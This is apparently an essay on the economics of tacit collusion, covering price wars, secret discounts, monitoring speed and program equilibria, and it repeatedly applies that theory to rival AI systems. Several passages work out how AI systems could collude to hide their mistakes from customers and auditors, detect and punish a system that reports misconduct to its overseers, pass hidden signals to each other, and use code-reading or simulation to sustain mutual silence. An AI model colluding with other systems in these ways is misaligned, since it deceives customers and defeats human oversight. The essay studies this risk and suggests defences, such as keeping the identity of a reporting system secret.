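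Green and Porter showed that repeated price wars could result from collusion that was working as intended, so an outsider shouldn't treat them as proof that collusion has failed. Officials had sometimes made that inference and argued that an industry with repeated price wars needed no intervention.

### What bad information costs

Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* has a simpler version with two sellers who compete on price. Suppose only two contract reviewers remain. They charge 10 dollars and make 900 dollars each in a normal month, but with probability α no customer orders anything that month. A reviewer with no orders can't tell whether there was no demand or its rival undercut it and took all the customers. So whenever either reviewer gets no orders, both compete for T months and earn nothing, then go back to charging 10 dollars.

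Let V be the value today of taking part in this arrangement at the start of a month of collusion. With probability 1 − α there are orders, and the reviewer earns 900 dollars and starts next month in the same position. With probability α it earns nothing now or during the T months of war, and then starts again. So

V = (1 − α)(900 + δV) + αδ^(T+1)V.

A reviewer that cheats makes almost 1,800 dollars if there are any orders, and a war always follows, which is worth (1 − α)1,800 + δ^(T+1)V. Requiring V to be at least that much gives, after some rearranging,

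2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

When δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a one-month war makes V about 7,430 dollars and cheating worth about 7,640, so the reviewers cheat. If the war lasts two months, V falls to about 6,920 dollars, but the value of cheating falls further, to 6,660, so they don't cheat. If both could see whether there had been any orders, they would need wars only after real cheating, and V would be 8,100 dollars. Their bad information costs them about 15% of the value of colluding. The table shows the shortest war that works for larger values of α.

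| Chance of a month without orders | Shortest war that deters cheating | Share of months spent at war | Value compared with fully observed collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 17% | 85% |
| 20% | 2 months | 29% | 75% |
| 30% | 4 months | 55% | 52% |
| 40% | 8 months | 76% | 33% |

When false alarms are common, the threat of a war deters cheating less, because a war is likely to come soon anyway. The reviewers then have to make each war longer. If α is above about 44%, even a permanent war isn't enough, and they can't collude.

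More patience hardly helps. At δ = 0.99, with the same chances of a month without orders, the reviewers would keep about 84% of the value when α is 0.1 and 53% when it is 0.3. Most of the loss comes from how often wars happen and how long they have to last, and both depend mainly on how easily the reviewers can mistake bad luck for cheating. Very patient AI systems would have the same problem if they used this kind of scheme.

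Cartels can limit the damage in other ways. In Green and Porter's setting, sellers do best by aiming for somewhat less than the full monopoly profit, which reduces the temptation to cheat and so allows fewer or shorter price wars. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), found that the best arrangement in which all sellers act alike needs only two modes, the most profitable collusion they can sustain and the harshest punishment they can sustain. The latest price determines which mode comes next. In the punishment mode, sellers produce even more than they would under ordinary competition. Because harsher punishment deters more cheating, sellers can use it less often.

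Rivals would probably struggle to settle on schemes like these without talking. Green and Porter thought a tacit version was logically possible, but they assumed an explicit agreement because the sellers have so much to coordinate. A laboratory experiment described in *Collusion with secret price cuts* supports their caution. Players colluded less when they had imperfect information, as the theory predicts, but they seemed to settle into plain competition instead of using a trigger and a price war.

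### When prices are secret but sales are not

In many real cartels, sellers negotiate prices privately with industrial buyers, so members monitor each other's sales instead of their prices. *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004) found that the threat of a general price war does not deter cheating in such a market if total demand is fixed.

Suppose two sellers agree to start a price war whenever either has more than 70% of the sales. If one seller cuts its price slightly, it becomes more likely to pass 70% and its rival becomes less likely to, and the two effects cancel exactly. A small cut therefore doesn't make a price war more likely, so the threat of one doesn't deter it.

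Collusion can still work if sellers that exceed their quotas compensate those that fall short, as in Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme. These payments remove the gain from secret discounts. The citric acid cartel came close to this scheme. Its members hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports, and they compensated each other by buying from one another. AI systems could in principle do the same by buying computing power or services, though these purchases would leave records that investigators could find.

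### The railway cartel

The best-known test of Green and Porter's theory comes from American railways. From 1880 to 1886, a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee tried to keep freight rates high, including those for grain travelling east from Chicago. Cartels were legal in the United States at the time, so the committee left unusually good weekly records.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used those records to test whether ordinary changes in cost and demand could explain all the movements in rates and volumes. They couldn't, and the data fitted better if he assumed the railways had switched between colluding and competing. Green and Porter give a numerical example close to his estimates, in which each week of collusion has a 2.5% chance of setting off a price war and each war lasts ten weeks. That works out at about one war a year, with a fifth of all weeks spent at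 war.

Real cheating, as well as hidden changes in demand, could have set off the price wars and caused this kind of switching. Ellison (1994) used the same cartel to compare Green and Porter's theory with one by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which the temptation to cheat is greatest during booms. He also looked for signs of secret price cuts. He found some support for Green and Porter. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added data on commodity markets and found that unexpected shocks in those markets set off the unstable periods, while regular cycles in demand did not. This also fits Green and Porter's theory, because a railway that could predict a fall in traffic would have no reason to blame its rivals for it.

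### What happened when Denmark published its concrete prices

If secrecy undermines collusion, publishing prices should make collusion easier. Denmark tested this by accident. In the early 1990s its competition authority suspected that makers of ready-mixed concrete weren't competing properly, and worried about rumours of large confidential discounts. In 1993 it decided to collect and publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping that buyers would use the figures to bargain.

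Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard studied the result in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997). As Overgaard and Møllgaard retell it, average prices rose by 15 to 20% within six months of the first publication, while general inflation was 1 to 2% a year and the cost of materials was stable or falling. Concrete can travel only about 20 to 30 kilometres, so each city is its own market, and the one around Aarhus had four producers. Their prices were far apart at first but close together a year later, and they more or less stopped giving large individual discounts. This is a before-and-after comparison in a single industry, but the timing and the lack of any rise in costs make other explanations hard to find. Overgaard and Møllgaard also cite two studies which found that American rail freight rates for grain rose after Congress made the railways disclose their contracts.

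Cartels have gone to some trouble to get such information. A group of Atlantic shipping lines proposed an enforcement body with full access to its members' records and the power to fine them up to $150,000 for breaking the pricing agreement. In the British tractor market, eight manufacturers and importers with 87% of sales received detailed figures on one another's retail sales, taken from government registration data. The European Commission objected, even though it made no separate allegation of price-fixing. It accepted the sharing of industry-wide totals but argued that, in such a concentrated market, competition depended on each firm being able to keep its moves secret.

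Public announcements can also help rivals agree on terms. Eight large US airlines owned a company that sent all of them each other's fares every day. An airline that disliked a discount fare could suggest that everyone withdraw it by attaching a last ticket date. If the others added the same date, the fare ended. If they didn't, the airline could change the date without having lost any sales. After several rounds, the airlines raised one class of cheap fares by $20 each way in hundreds of markets. The US government settled its case against the airlines by making them stop using such dates.

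The effect of price information on competition depends on who has it. Overgaard and Møllgaard think competition would be strongest if buyers knew every price and sellers knew nothing about each other's, but they admit this is hard to arrange because sellers can usually see whatever buyers can. Even informing only buyers could weaken competition. Well-informed buyers give more business to a seller that cuts its price, which makes cheating more tempting, but they also make the price war that follows more severe, which discourages cheating. Most economists expect the temptation to be the larger effect, but some models with only a few sellers give the opposite result.

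### Why some cartels prefer secrecy

Several real cartels limited what their own members could see, although the concrete and tractor cases suggest that colluders always want to know more about each other. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) explains these limits by pointing out that information also helps a would-be cheat plan a more profitable deviation.

"Maintaining Privacy in Cartels" shows that privacy can be best for cartels whose members each keep to a home market. Suppose two AI systems have divided the customers between them, and the second system's customers order either 100 or 300 jobs a month, with equal probability. Each job brings a profit of 6 dollars, and raiding the other's market would end the collusion, losing the first system 1,500 dollars of future profit. If the first system can't tell a busy month from a quiet one, it expects to gain only 1,200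 dollars from a raid, so it does better to stay out. If it could tell, it would wait for a busy month and take 1,800 dollars, which is more than it would lose.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, found a similar practice in a group of firms that rigged auctions. The group chose the winner in advance and, when it worried about defection, hid the winner's planned bid from the other members. A firm that wanted to cheat then had to guess how low to bid, and could still lose the auction. The paper's model, fitted to the group's bids, implies that choosing the winning bid at random and hiding it may raise the firms' profits by about 56%.

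These results are compatible with Stigler's, because a cartel still needs to know that someone has cheated. But it would like to hide from its members the information that helps them choose when to cheat and by how much. Secrecy is therefore poor evidence of innocence, though Wolitzky told MIT News that firms under suspicion often defend themselves by pointing to how little information they shared.

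Communication can also help rivals collude when they can't observe each other, even if nobody can verify what they say. Awaya and Krishna, in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), studied firms that can't see each other's prices or sales but report their own sales to one another. When all the firms charge the same price, their sales tend to rise and fall together, so honest reports roughly match. A firm that secretly cuts its price can no longer estimate the others' sales well from its own. It therefore can't easily invent a report that matches theirs, and the mismatch exposes the price cut. Under some conditions, firms that exchange such reports can sustain much higher profits than firms that don't communicate.

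This is no longer tacit collusion in the ordinary sense, since the firms communicate regularly to enforce it. But AI systems could do the same by exchanging as little as one number a month. If they can pass these numbers unnoticed, keeping prices and sales private protects their customers much less than Stigler's theory suggests.

### What rival AI systems could see of each other

Stigler extended his theory beyond price. Some forms of competition, such as advertising or better products, are easy for rivals to see, while others, such as private licensing deals, are hard to detect. He expected rivals to collude on what they could observe and agree about, and to keep competing on the rest. The work AI systems do for people can be divided in much the same way.

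| What a system or its developer does | What rivals could see |
|---|---|
| Changes a public price | The new price, at once |
| Releases a model for anyone to use | What the model can do, once they test it |
| Publishes a safety report | The claims in the report, though not whether they are true |
| Gives one customer a private discount | Nothing directly, but perhaps the loss of a customer |
| Lets one customer inspect more of its work | Nothing directly, but perhaps the loss of a customer |
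| Does more careful work on a confidential job | Very little |
| Tells humans about another system's misconduct | Nothing, unless the humans visibly act on it |

Collusion looks most feasible on the public price that individual users and small businesses pay. Each of these customers buys little, so a seller would have to offer a discount to thousands of them to gain much, and it couldn't do that in secret. A secret discount works much better with a large company or government department that negotiates its own contract in private. Rivals may notice that they have lost the customer, but they would have to rule out many innocent reasons before concluding that someone cheated. If a government publishes every bid, sellers can no longer undercut each other in secret, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

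Systems might also compete on how much of their work a customer can check. Rivals can see a system's standard terms, but not whether it privately gives one client fuller records. So systems may find it harder to collude on withholding information from large clients than from the general public.

Reports to humans are the hardest deviation to detect. If one system tells its overseers that another is hiding mistakes, no customers switch sellers, which is the main evidence of cheating in Stigler's account. The other systems can only watch for consequences, such as the accused system being suddenly changed or withdrawn, and developers do both for many ordinary reasons. If such events happened in 30% of periods even without a report, and the systems treated each one as a betrayal, they would lose about half the value of colluding, based on Tirole's model. They would probably lose more, because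 the model assumes that a deviation always produces the suspicious event, while humans may act on a report late, quietly or not at all.

Even systems that are sure one of them has reported the others may not know which one did. They would then have to punish every system, including those that kept silent. This gives humans a reason to keep the identity of a system that reports others secret.

The Danish case suggests that making AI systems more open could also help them collude. A public register showing who had reported whom, and what each system had disclosed to its overseers, would help humans check on AI. It would also give the systems the kind of record that the tractor companies had, and they might read it more closely than most people would. Industry-wide totals would be less useful to colluders, unless there were very few systems. According to *Information exchange in cartels*, the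 Japanese competition authority refused to let two titanium producers exchange even their combined sales, because each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

The theory so far assumes that rivals can learn about one another only from their behavior. AI systems that could read each other's code might be able to predict a secret deal or a report to humans without observing it.

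## Does reacting faster make collusion more stable?

Pricing software can respond to a rival's price cut within seconds, while a human cartel might take weeks. When everyone can see the cut, reacting faster makes collusion more stable. But when rivals have to infer cheating from noisy evidence, deciding more often leaves less evidence for each decision, which makes collusion impossible in some markets.

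### When everyone can see the cheating

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) measured the benefit of speed in a laboratory. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators earned 10 points each, and two defectors earned 4 or 8 each, depending on the version. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 14 or 18, and the cooperator earned nothing. Students changed partners after each 60-second match.

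Some students could switch at any moment and saw their partner's switches almost instantly. After some practice, they spent nearly 80% of the time in mutual cooperation. The figure was about 30% for students who made only eight decisions a minute, and those who made a single decision almost never cooperated. In further sessions with between 2 and 60 decisions a minute, cooperation rose steadily as decisions became more frequent, and at 60 it was close to the level reached when students could switch at any time.

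Every match had a known end, so by backward induction nobody should have cooperated at all. Friedman and Oprea draw on an idea of Roy Radner's to explain why players did. Suppose a player plans to cooperate until the last decision unless the partner defects first. If the partner does, the player is exploited once and misses one chance to exploit a cooperator. In the easiest version of the game, the player then earns 8 points less than with a perfectly timed defection. That averages one point per decision over eight decisions, but only about 0.13 over 60. Defecting far too early loses much more, so a player who can react quickly has little to lose by waiting.

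This weakens the earlier case for fixed retirement dates. If AI systems can see and respond to each other's moves every day, a retirement date a year away may disrupt collusion only in the last few days. The students played in pairs, though, and larger groups might behave differently.

### When a signal arrives now and then

If rivals can't see each other's conduct, speed and patience have different effects. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separated three changes that economists had tended to treat as one: a lower interest rate, a shorter time between decisions, and a shorter delay before news arrives. These are equivalent only with perfect monitoring. With imperfect monitoring, the effect of quicker decisions depends on whether the players are watching for signs of cheating or signs of good conduct.

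Suppose two AI systems both hide their mistakes from customers. Each gains 10 points a month from this, and a system that secretly starts disclosing its mistakes gains another 10. If they compete openly, neither gains anything. Neither can see what the other tells its customers, but both find out when a regulator carries out a surprise inspection. Inspections happen on average once every 20 months while both systems hide their mistakes, and once every two months if one is disclosing them.

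If the systems reconsider every day, one day of cheating gains a third of a point and raises that day's chance of an inspection by about 1.5 percentage points. A punishment that takes away 22 points, or about two and a half months of competition, is enough to deter cheating. While both systems keep quiet, an inspection happens on only one day in 600, so the expected loss from these punishments is about a ninth of what the systems gain by colluding. If they reconsidered every hour, the gain from cheating and the added risk would shrink together, and the same punishment would still deter it.

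Now suppose the systems learn about each other only from customers' public complaints that no system will admit its mistakes. These complaints come once every two months while both systems keep quiet about their mistakes, and once every 20 months if one starts admitting them, since its customers have less to complain about. The sign of cheating is now a day without complaints. A day of cheating again adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of such a day, so the punishment must again be a loss of 22 points. But about 98% of days pass without a complaint even when neither system cheats. The systems would have to accept an expected loss of 22 points a day to protect a gain of a third of a point, so they can't collude in this way however patient they are.

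They would do much better if they were slower. If each could change its conduct only every six months, a half-year without complaints would be good evidence of cheating, because it would happen about 5% of the time if both kept quiet and 74% of the time if one cheated. If they discounted the future only slightly, they could then keep about 93% of the gain from colluding.

Releasing the information in batches has a similar effect, even if the systems can still act every day. If somebody collects the complaints and publishes them only twice a year, neither system learns anything in between that would make it change its behavior. Either could cheat for a day or two and hardly affect the half-year's total, so the punishment has to be much harsher to deter this. On these numbers, the systems could keep about 60% of the gain if they discounted the future by 1% a month.

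### When the evidence is a fluctuating price

Unlike an inspection, which either happens or doesn't, a price moves all the time. In their 2007 paper *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied two firms that choose their output and see only a noisy market price, much as in Green and Porter's account of price wars. They found that as the time between decisions shrinks towards zero, the firms' profits fall to the competitive level.

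This requires the information to arrive continuously, without sudden events, and the firms to be able to respond to it quickly. The price must also depend only on total output, so that the firms can't tell from it which of them cheated.

In their numerical example, the average price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Two competing firms produce a third of a unit each and earn 0.111 a year each. Two colluding firms produce a quarter each and earn 0.125, which is 12.5% more. If one of them cheats as profitably as it can, the expected price falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Over a year, the average price has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the fall is obvious. Over shorter periods, random noise in the price has less time to average out. The last two columns of the table assume that the firms suspect cheating whenever the average price is below 0.4375, halfway between the two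 expected prices.

| Time between decisions | Standard deviation of the average price | Fall caused by cheating, in standard deviations | Chance of suspicion if nobody cheats | Chance of suspicion if one firm cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.03 | 4.2 | 2% | 98% |
| One month | 0.10 | 1.2 | 27% | 73% |
| One day | 0.57 | 0.2 | 46% | 54% |

With daily decisions, the test is barely better than chance. A lower cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cheating.

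Halving the time between decisions halves what a firm can gain by cheating before the next one, but reduces the chance of a false alarm by only about 30%. As decisions get faster, mistaken price wars therefore happen more often each year, until they wipe out everything the firms gain by colluding. With an interest rate of 10% a year, firms that decide 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5% more than they would by competing.

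This is odd, because anyone could easily tell from a long enough price chart whether the firms were colluding. Yet the firms can't fix the problem by ignoring daily prices and judging each other on the yearly average. If prices have been high for the first six months, each firm knows that the yearly average is probably safe and produces more. If prices have been low, each expects the other to share the cost of bringing them back up. Both firms can foresee this, so they overproduce from the start.

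More patience wouldn't cause this problem. If the time between decisions stays fixed and the interest rate falls towards zero, the firms can get close to full collusion by reserving harsh punishments for extremely low prices. So a very patient AI system and a very fast one could have quite different prospects for collusion, even though both have a discount factor close to 1.

### How colluders could get round the problem

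The cartel that sold the amino acid lysine first tried to collude by watching a target price. Prices fell, the European producers blamed the American company ADM, and ADM's representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers." ADM was overproducing. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and any company that sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that the monthly figures let the cartel identify the cheat and also replaced a continuous stream of information with occasional reports.

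Payments between the firms are not enough by themselves if nobody can tell who cheated, because a payment that discourages one firm from overproducing encourages the other. But any clear information, such as an independent industry survey, can help if it arrives at fixed intervals that don't shrink as the firms get faster. This is another reason to worry about official registers of AI systems' conduct, because systems that couldn't collude by watching noisy daily data might be able to with a reliable quarterly report.

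Rivals could also agree to decide less often. They would choose a moderate speed if each firm could see the other's. If speeds are secret, each firm picks the fastest available so it can respond to the latest price, and the collusion fails. An AI system could easily break a promise to respond only once a month, so its rivals would probably doubt the promise.

The impossibility result also covers only strategies that depend on public information. Sannikov and Skrzypacz leave open whether more complicated private strategies could do better. Firms with limited capacity can sometimes collude if they pay each other, and firms with clearly different products may be able to tell who cheated. If cheating also made prices more erratic, fast rivals could learn from the size of the price swings as well as from the average price.

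Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the theory on 96 students at Tilburg University. The students played in pairs. Each chose to produce 3 or 4 units and saw only a noisy price. Some could change their output every period, some every two periods and some every three. The experimenters set the payoffs so that, in theory, collusion could last only when students could change their output every two periods.

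Overall, students chose the lower, cooperative output 24.7% of the time at the fastest speed, 25.4% at the middle speed and 20.5% at the slowest, but the differences were not statistically significant. Over seven matches, cooperation declined at the fast and slow speeds but not at the middle one. By the last two matches, it was highest at the middle speed, though not significantly higher than at the fastest. With only four independent groups of students at each speed, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It weakly supports the theory, but it did not reproduce the large advantage that speed gave Friedman and Oprea's students.

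### Higher prices without collusion

Fast reactions can also raise prices when nobody is colluding. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected frequent price data on allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them once a week. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

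Brown and MacKay's explanation for this doesn't rely on any threat of punishment. If a weekly retailer cuts its price on Sunday, an hourly retailer can respond almost at once and stay cheaper for the rest of the week. The weekly retailer therefore gains little from a low price and sets a higher one. The hourly retailer can then raise its own price and still be cheaper. Customers pay more, but this isn't tacit collusion, because the hourly retailer is only doing what is most profitable at the time.

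Using a model fitted to the market, Brown and MacKay estimated that these differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. These figures depend on the model, since they couldn't observe the same market without the algorithms. Slow retailers might also charge more for other reasons, such as having more loyal customers.

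In their theory, prices can rise even when every firm uses equally fast software. If each firm commits to a simple formula based on its rivals' prices, prices can stay as high as under full collusion. But not all such formulas make sense. In 2011, one bookseller on Amazon set its price for a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price eventually reached nearly $24 million.

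Higher competitive profits also make returning to competition a weaker punishment, so Brown and MacKay suggest that pricing algorithms could make ordinary collusion less likely. Suppose each of the three contract reviewers could make 200 dollars a month without colluding, instead of nothing. If the profits from colluding and from cheating stayed the same, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.67 to 0.75.

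### What AI systems could answer quickly

Speed would help AI systems most in policing public prices and standard terms, and much less in policing private discounts or confidential reports to overseers. If the only evidence of cheating is a slight change in sales, checking it every minute instead of every month would mostly give the systems more chances to punish an innocent rival. But a fast system could safely act on a leaked document that shows what a rival did, because such a document is a rare and distinct sign of cheating.

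Even when a system notices cheating at once, it may have to wait to respond. Suppose all the customers sign one-year contracts in January. A system that undercuts its rivals in January keeps the business until the following January, even if they find out within a second, so the reaction lag is a year. For systems with an expected lifetime of one year, this gives a discount factor of about 0.37, too low for even two sellers of identical goods to collude. If the contracts expire at different times of year, rivals can respond sooner by competing for the next ones to expire.

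Much of what AI systems might pursue besides sales also changes slowly. A company can't build a data centre overnight, even if its software detects a rival's plans right away. If one system helps a government write a law that favours that system, the others may have to wait for the next session of parliament to try to change the law, however quickly they plan their response.

But slow deviations can give rivals more warning. If a system's owner starts building a data centre in breach of a tacit agreement, the others may see the construction site long before the data centre is usable, and can start to retaliate before the cheat has gained anything. The lag that matters is the time from when the cheat starts to benefit to when retaliation starts to hurt it. For a large, visible project, that lag could be short even if both sides move slowly.

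## What changes when rivals can read each other's code or weights?

In all the models so far, collusion has depended on patience and on detecting cheating. Rivals that can read each other's code might need neither. If a system can see from a rival's code that the rival is going to cheat, it can refuse to cooperate from the start, so the rival gains nothing by cheating.

Suppose an auditor questions two AI systems from different companies, once and separately, about each other's mistakes. A system that reports the other's mistakes gains 1 point, perhaps because the auditor trusts it more. A system that keeps quiet saves the other 3 points. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 points, and if both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each system gets 1 point more by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the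 payoffs that the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld uses in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). The systems never meet again, so caring more about future points would not give them a reason to keep quiet.

Now let each system inspect the other before the auditor arrives, and report if it sees that the other plans to. Let q be the probability that it spots such a plan. A system that plans to report gets 1 point if the other spots the plan and 4 if not, or 4 − 3q on average. Keeping quiet is worth 3, so reporting stops paying once q reaches one third. If D, C and N are again the payoffs from deviating, colluding and competing, the general condition is

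q ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The right-hand side is the formula for the critical discount factor. A high enough chance that a rival reads the plan in advance can therefore sustain collusion in a single encounter, just as enough patience can in a repeated one.

Legibility is how far one system can predict another by inspecting its code or weights. It would help colluders most in guarding against reports to humans, where their other methods are weakest because a report is so hard to detect afterwards. But each system would keep quiet only if the other would, so neither has a fixed plan for the other to read. Game theorists have found several ways to write programs that avoid this circularity.

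### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one.

The oldest solution is a program that keeps quiet if the other program is identical to it and reports otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. A player that submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because the program reports. McAfee described such programs in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz developed the general theory in *Program equilibrium* (2004), building on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

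This solution is fragile. Andrew Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), notes that adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the two versions defect against each other. Rival companies that write their software separately would not produce identical text by accident. They would have to agree on it beforehand, and the collusion would then hardly be tacit.

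Looser tests of a program's text are easier to fool. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

Exact copies are less far-fetched for AI systems than for people, since two competing businesses can rent the same model. But their systems would still have different instructions, memories and data, which all affect what they do.

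### Cooperation by proof

A program could ignore how the other's code is worded and work out what it will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In the auditor example, FairBot keeps quiet only if it can prove that the other system will do the same.

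It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short version of the argument:

- Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate.
- If a proof of P existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
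- The programs' own system of logic can establish that last step. It can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
- Löb's theorem holds that a system able to prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
- A proof of P therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

This works even if two programmers write their FairBots quite differently. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements. The original version could search for proofs without limit, but Critch showed the argument still holds for programs that can check only proofs up to a certain length, if that length is large enough.

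Small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. Consider a program that keeps quiet unless it can prove that the other will report. Two copies of it report on each other, even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot. By the same logic as before, a proof that they report would make them report, so the proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, collected many puzzles of this kind and argued that game theory is not yet equipped to handle them. They left open what happens when the trusting program meets a FairBot with a limited search. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, gave a computer-checked proof, for one specific system of logic, that the trusting program keeps quiet and FairBot reports.

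However, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

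Suppose both systems in the auditor example use this program with ε = 0.05. System A has a 95% chance of simulating system B, the simulated B has a 95% chance of simulating A, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs falls in the other 5% and keeps quiet without simulating anything. The program simulating it copies that choice, and so does each program above that one, up to A. So A certainly keeps quiet, and so does B. Each system needs 20 program runs on average, counting its own, and more than 100 in only about 0.6% of cases.

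If B always reports instead, A nearly always sees this in its simulation and reports as well. B gets 4 points in the 5% of cases where A doesn't look and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 1.15. If B reports at random half the time, it averages about 2.08 points. Both averages are below the 3 points it would get by keeping quiet.

| Chance of keeping quiet without looking (ε) | Average program runs per system | Average points for a rival that always reports |
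|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 3.10 |

The scheme works as long as ε is no more than two thirds, so that each program simulates the other at least a third of the time, the same threshold as before. Cooper and colleagues explain that the programs are in effect playing a repeated game inside their simulations. Each simulation is one round, and 1 − ε is the chance of another round, so it serves as the discount factor. But the programmer chooses ε, so a system that its developer will withdraw tonight could collude this way as easily as one that will run for years.

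Running the simulations takes computing power. If each run reduced a system's payoff by a tenth of a point, a system with ε = 0.05 would lose 2 of its 3 points and do no better than if both had reported. With ε = 0.25, it would lose only 0.4.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that the two robust approaches are compatible. A program that simulates can cooperate with one that looks for proofs, so rival developers would not have to settle on the same method.

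Cooperation through simulation is harder in larger groups. If each of three programs simulates both of the others whenever it runs simulations, then at ε = 0.05 each run sets off 1.9 more on average, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. A program may also be unable to tell whom to punish, because a rival that defects in a simulation may only be punishing the third program.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes in advance how long the chain of simulations will be, so they all stop together and can detect which one defected first. Cooper and colleagues also proved that, without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation cannot reach every outcome that other programs can. The need for shared random numbers may be a minor obstacle for AI systems, which could take them from a public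 lottery.

### Many outcomes are stable

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. The theorem covers any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like. Some program equilibrium produces those payoffs if and only if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. This is true even if the players meet only once.

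In the auditor example the minimax payoff is 1, because a system can always get that much by reporting. Both systems keeping quiet is therefore stable, but so is both reporting. In another stable arrangement, A always keeps quiet and B does so only one time in three, which gives A an average of 1 point and B about 3.67. Each program enforces this arrangement by checking that the other is exactly the agreed program and reporting if it isn't.

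So being able to read each other's code or weights makes collusion possible but doesn't by itself cause it. If one program always reports, regardless of what it reads, its rival's best response is to report too. Duclaux and colleagues proved that such outcomes remain stable no matter how much the programs can see of each other. Rivals still have to agree on terms, and reading each other's code gives them more possible terms to choose from.

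Selection might determine whether rival AI systems cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues took eight simple programs, including FairBot with a limited search, and simulated populations in which programs that scored better in a prisoner's dilemma became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended up cooperating, although universal defection was also stable.

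They then gave each program only a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. It cooperated only if it was confident enough that its rival was one it would cooperate with. Transparency ran from 0, where a program learned nothing about its rival's identity, to 1, where it knew exactly which program it faced. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. The transparency needed was at most 0.14 when programs required only 50% confidence, and 1 when they required certainty.

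The thresholds depend on eight toy programs that the researchers picked, so they are weak evidence about real AI systems. The sudden jump is more interesting because, if something like it holds for AI systems, slow improvements in how well they can read each other might have no effect on collusion for years and then a large one.

### Firms that decode each other's prices

Human firms already have a crude way of publishing a program. A shop that promises to match any competitor's lower price has announced how it will respond to a price cut. Suppose all three contract reviewers make this promise and one then cuts its price to $9.99. The other two match it at once, so the cut wins no customers. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, whatever the others do.

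Bruno Salcedo (2015), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, went further and argued that collusion may be inevitable between firms that can decode each other's algorithms. He studied two firms whose algorithms respond quickly to market conditions, including the other's price. Each firm must keep its algorithm in the short run but can revise it from time to time, and may have decoded its rival's algorithm before it does. For some parameter ranges, the firms' joint profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

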